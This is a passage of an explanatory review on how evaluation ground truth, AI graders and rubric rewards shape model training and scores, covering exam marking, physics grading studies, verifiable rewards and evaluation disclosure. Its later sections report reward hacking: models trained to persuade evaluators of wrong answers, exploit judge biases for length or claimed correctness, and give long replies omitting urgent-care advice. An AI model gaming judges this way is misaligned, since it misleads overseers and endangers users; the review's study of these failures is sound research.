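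This affects how to read the most quoted statistics. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, estimates that about 81 in 100 candidates who take A levels in mathematics, further mathematics and physics get three "right" grades, compared with about 20 in 100 who take English language, English literature and history. A mathematics grade that differs from the definitive one probably reflects a mistake. The other 80 candidates in the English and history group include some whose examiners made mistakes and some whose examiners reasonably valued different things in an essay, and Ofqual's data doesn't show which are which.

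### One subject, several kinds of work

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subject the same and varies the format. AI models marked four sets of physics work that people had already marked. The paper compares the AI and human rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match.

| Work | How human markers agreed | Rank correlation between AI models and people |
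|---|---|---|
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | All three gave the same mark on 76.7% | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| 771 university exam questions | One marker each | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 55 scripts of five short essays | Average rank correlation of 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| 1,400 scientific plots | Pairs differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70 | 0.84 to 0.91 |

The models had no official solutions or mark schemes for the questions and essays in this table. The plots had no detailed mark scheme either, only a general scale from 0 to 5, yet agreement was high. A marker can presumably see whether a plot has sensible axes, units and labels without detailed rules.

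The five human markers' marks for the same essay differed by an average of 6.8 out of 100. Two marks picked at random from across all the essays would differ by about 6.9, so the markers agreed on a typical mark but hardly at all on which essays were better.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the models a mark scheme and five marked example scripts. The gap between the average of the models' marks and the average human mark fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2. The models now looked more accurate than the people, but their rank correlation was still only 0.03. By a rough calculation from the spread of the human marks, a marker who gave every script the same average mark would be off by only about 2.3. The models had learned what marks people usually give, and an evaluator who looked only at average error would mistake this for good judgement.

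Yeadon and colleagues also gave the models deliberately false solutions to the school and textbook questions, such as an answer ten times too large. The models' combined error rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%, and in some cases all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. An AI grader with a wrong answer key is therefore likely to follow it, even when it could have recognised the right answer without the key.

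The formats differed in other ways too. AI models wrote the answers to the school, textbook and exam questions, so students' answers might be harder to mark. The essays were fairly similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank, whereas the plots ranged from very good to very poor. Some essays discussed the philosophers Kuhn and Popper, so they were less like physics than the calculations were. The study shows that agreement varies greatly within a physics degree, but it doesn't show that the essay format alone was responsible.

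Together, the exam and physics studies suggest that a task's form matters more than its subject. When Rhead and colleagues compared only questions worth six marks, in seven subjects that included physics, English language and history, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark roughly 46–75% of the time. Geography was near the bottom of that range. STEM is a useful first guess mainly because STEM exams contain many short questions with one acceptable answer, so it is a poor guide to a physics essay or a decision about which experiment to fund.

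Evaluators can't simply choose the form that gives the most agreement, though. If an exam board replaced English essays with multiple-choice questions about the plot, a machine could mark them almost perfectly, but the exam would no longer measure whether pupils can build an argument. The subject still matters because it affects which questions are worth asking.

### Rewards that a program can compute

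The form of a task also affects how easily developers can train AI to do it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. If a program can check the result, the reward can be as simple as this:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it isn't

Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual look-up and games as suitable areas for it, and only the first three are clearly STEM.

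One common training method has the model attempt each problem several times. If three of eight attempts are right, the method makes attempts like those three more likely, because they scored above average, and attempts like the other five less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems of suitable difficulty and a reward that separates good attempts from bad ones.

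*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that a fixed check leaves the model no flawed judge to exploit, and that the only way to fail is to pass the check without being correct. That exception is large, because the incomplete software tests and wrong answer keys described earlier would reward a model for incorrect answers that pass.

Developers have had less feedback to train models on when no program can check the answer. Cooper and colleagues, who built the Conceptual Reasoning Index, say that models are typically worse at such tasks because training depends heavily on reliable feedback.

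### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the method to open-ended questions in medicine and science. For each question, an AI model read a good reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria with different weights. An AI judge then scored the attempts. In one version, it checked each criterion separately and a program combined the results:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

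Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge thinks the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a key, this is the same as a verifiable reward. In the other version, which worked better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on health conversations from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others.

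| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added twelve. Rubrics clearly helped, but much of the benefit depended on already having a good answer. The same AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the training rewards and scored the study's main HealthBench tests, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that judge scores highly. However, models trained with rubrics also did up to 7% better than models trained with simple ratings on a multiple-choice science test, where results depend much less on how a judge scores answers.

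Rubrics can be useful even when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers. It also cites a study in which combining rubrics with verifiable rewards worked better than either alone.

### Whether checkable skills carry over

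Developers would need fewer rubrics if training on mathematics also improved a model's judgement elsewhere. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested a related question in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. Some copies got their rewards from a program that checked the answer, and others from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between replies and is never given a correct answer.

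| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, scored by a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

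The last column gives the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's reply, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics carried over, raising this share from 4% to 30%. But training on chat raised it to 61%, and a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects reached only 30%.

In the other direction, training on chat improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did, although checking answers with a program still helped slightly on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning from people's preferences.

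These results come from small models. The test of open-ended requests measures which reply an AI judge prefers, and this is close to what a reward model rewards, so chat training had an advantage. The study also can't show whether either kind of training improves expert judgement, such as choosing between research proposals.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives more direct but less controlled evidence. The best models have nearly mastered its decision theory questions, but not its task of rating philosophical arguments. Both require abstract reasoning that experiments can't check, so the form of the question again seems to matter. The models' steady improvement suggests that developers' training helps judgement, but the index can't show how much of that improvement came from training on checkable tasks.

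### When training rewards looking right

If the target is someone's judgement, a model can raise its reward by doing better work or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an AI judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias might be a preference for long replies, flattery or assurances that the reply is correct. Training increases the sum of true quality and bias, and researchers can't observe true quality separately, so a rising score may be entirely due to bias.

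*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with human judges. Models trained on an imperfect model of people's approval learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers or programs that passed every test, people mistook wrong answers for right ones much less often. On factual questions, the models' explanations were also less convincing, and people tended to say they were unsure.

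AI judges have similar weaknesses. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that they could give high scores to replies that merely claimed to be correct. The judge also often gave full marks to every reply to a prompt, so the rubric score couldn't be used to tell better replies from worse ones. The paper's remedy was to make the judge quote supporting text from the reply for each criterion about content.

A better judge solves part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weak AI judge and checked that judge's verdicts against those of three stronger judges. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria the weak judge had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge in training, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving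 full credit for a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's replies covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric left out things that mattered.

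*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to adding up scores for separate criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling a parent to seek urgent care. A short reply that gives this advice and meets four other criteria scores 0.5, while a long reply that omits it but meets eight others scores 0.8, so training favours the long reply.

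In the experiment, rubric training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, which test whether a reply gets the main decision right, the model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The reward explains this behaviour. Before any training, adding the name of a relevant item to a reply raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

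The remedy was to sort the criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it. Each group also had a condition that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, so physicians might assess the replies differently.

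The same study compared trained and untrained models in other fields, using two AI judges without rubrics. In creative and other writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. These two judges therefore agreed more about writing than about science, the reverse of what a developer might expect.

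### What an evaluation should disclose

Someone reading a score usually can't tell what kind of target lies behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers what developers and other organisations have reported about 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the tool checks for.

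Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

The tool traces each score through five levels instead of attaching it to a benchmark's name. For example, it traces GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH" through the MATH family, Artificial Analysis' collection of results, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics questions and the accuracy measure. Reuel and colleagues also flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported a score, and whether it is comparable with others. None of these four signals can show that an answer key is right, because two organisations could reproduce the same score against the same wrong key.

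That is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it intends to measure. One aspect the review distinguishes is content validity, or whether the tasks cover everything important about the ability. The test of research proposals is weak here, because it dropped the close choices on which researchers most need advice. Two other aspects are convergent validity, or whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity, or whether they are uncorrelated with scores on tests of different abilities.

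*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking this statistically. If MATH, FrontierMath and other benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should be related. Such a relationship is useful evidence, but it can also come from a shared flaw. If three tests of advice used the same AI judge, and it gave longer replies higher scores, results on the three tests would be related because they all rewarded length.

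For a reader to judge the ground truth itself, an evaluation would need to report at least:

- what fixes the correct answer and, if it is people's judgement, who they were and how the evaluator chose them
- how many people judged each item, and how often they agreed before any discussion, with and without a correction for chance
- how the evaluator combined conflicting judgements, and which items it dropped
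- roughly how many entries in the answer key are wrong, and what score a perfect system would get
- who or what graded the outputs, and how an AI grader compares with people on the same items
- whether the developer trained the model on similar criteria or with the same judge

Much of this would fit on a few lines. For HealthBench, they would have to include the fact that nobody knows what a perfect system would score. A developer that had trained its model on similar rubrics would also need to disclose that training, since a higher score might then come with worse advice.
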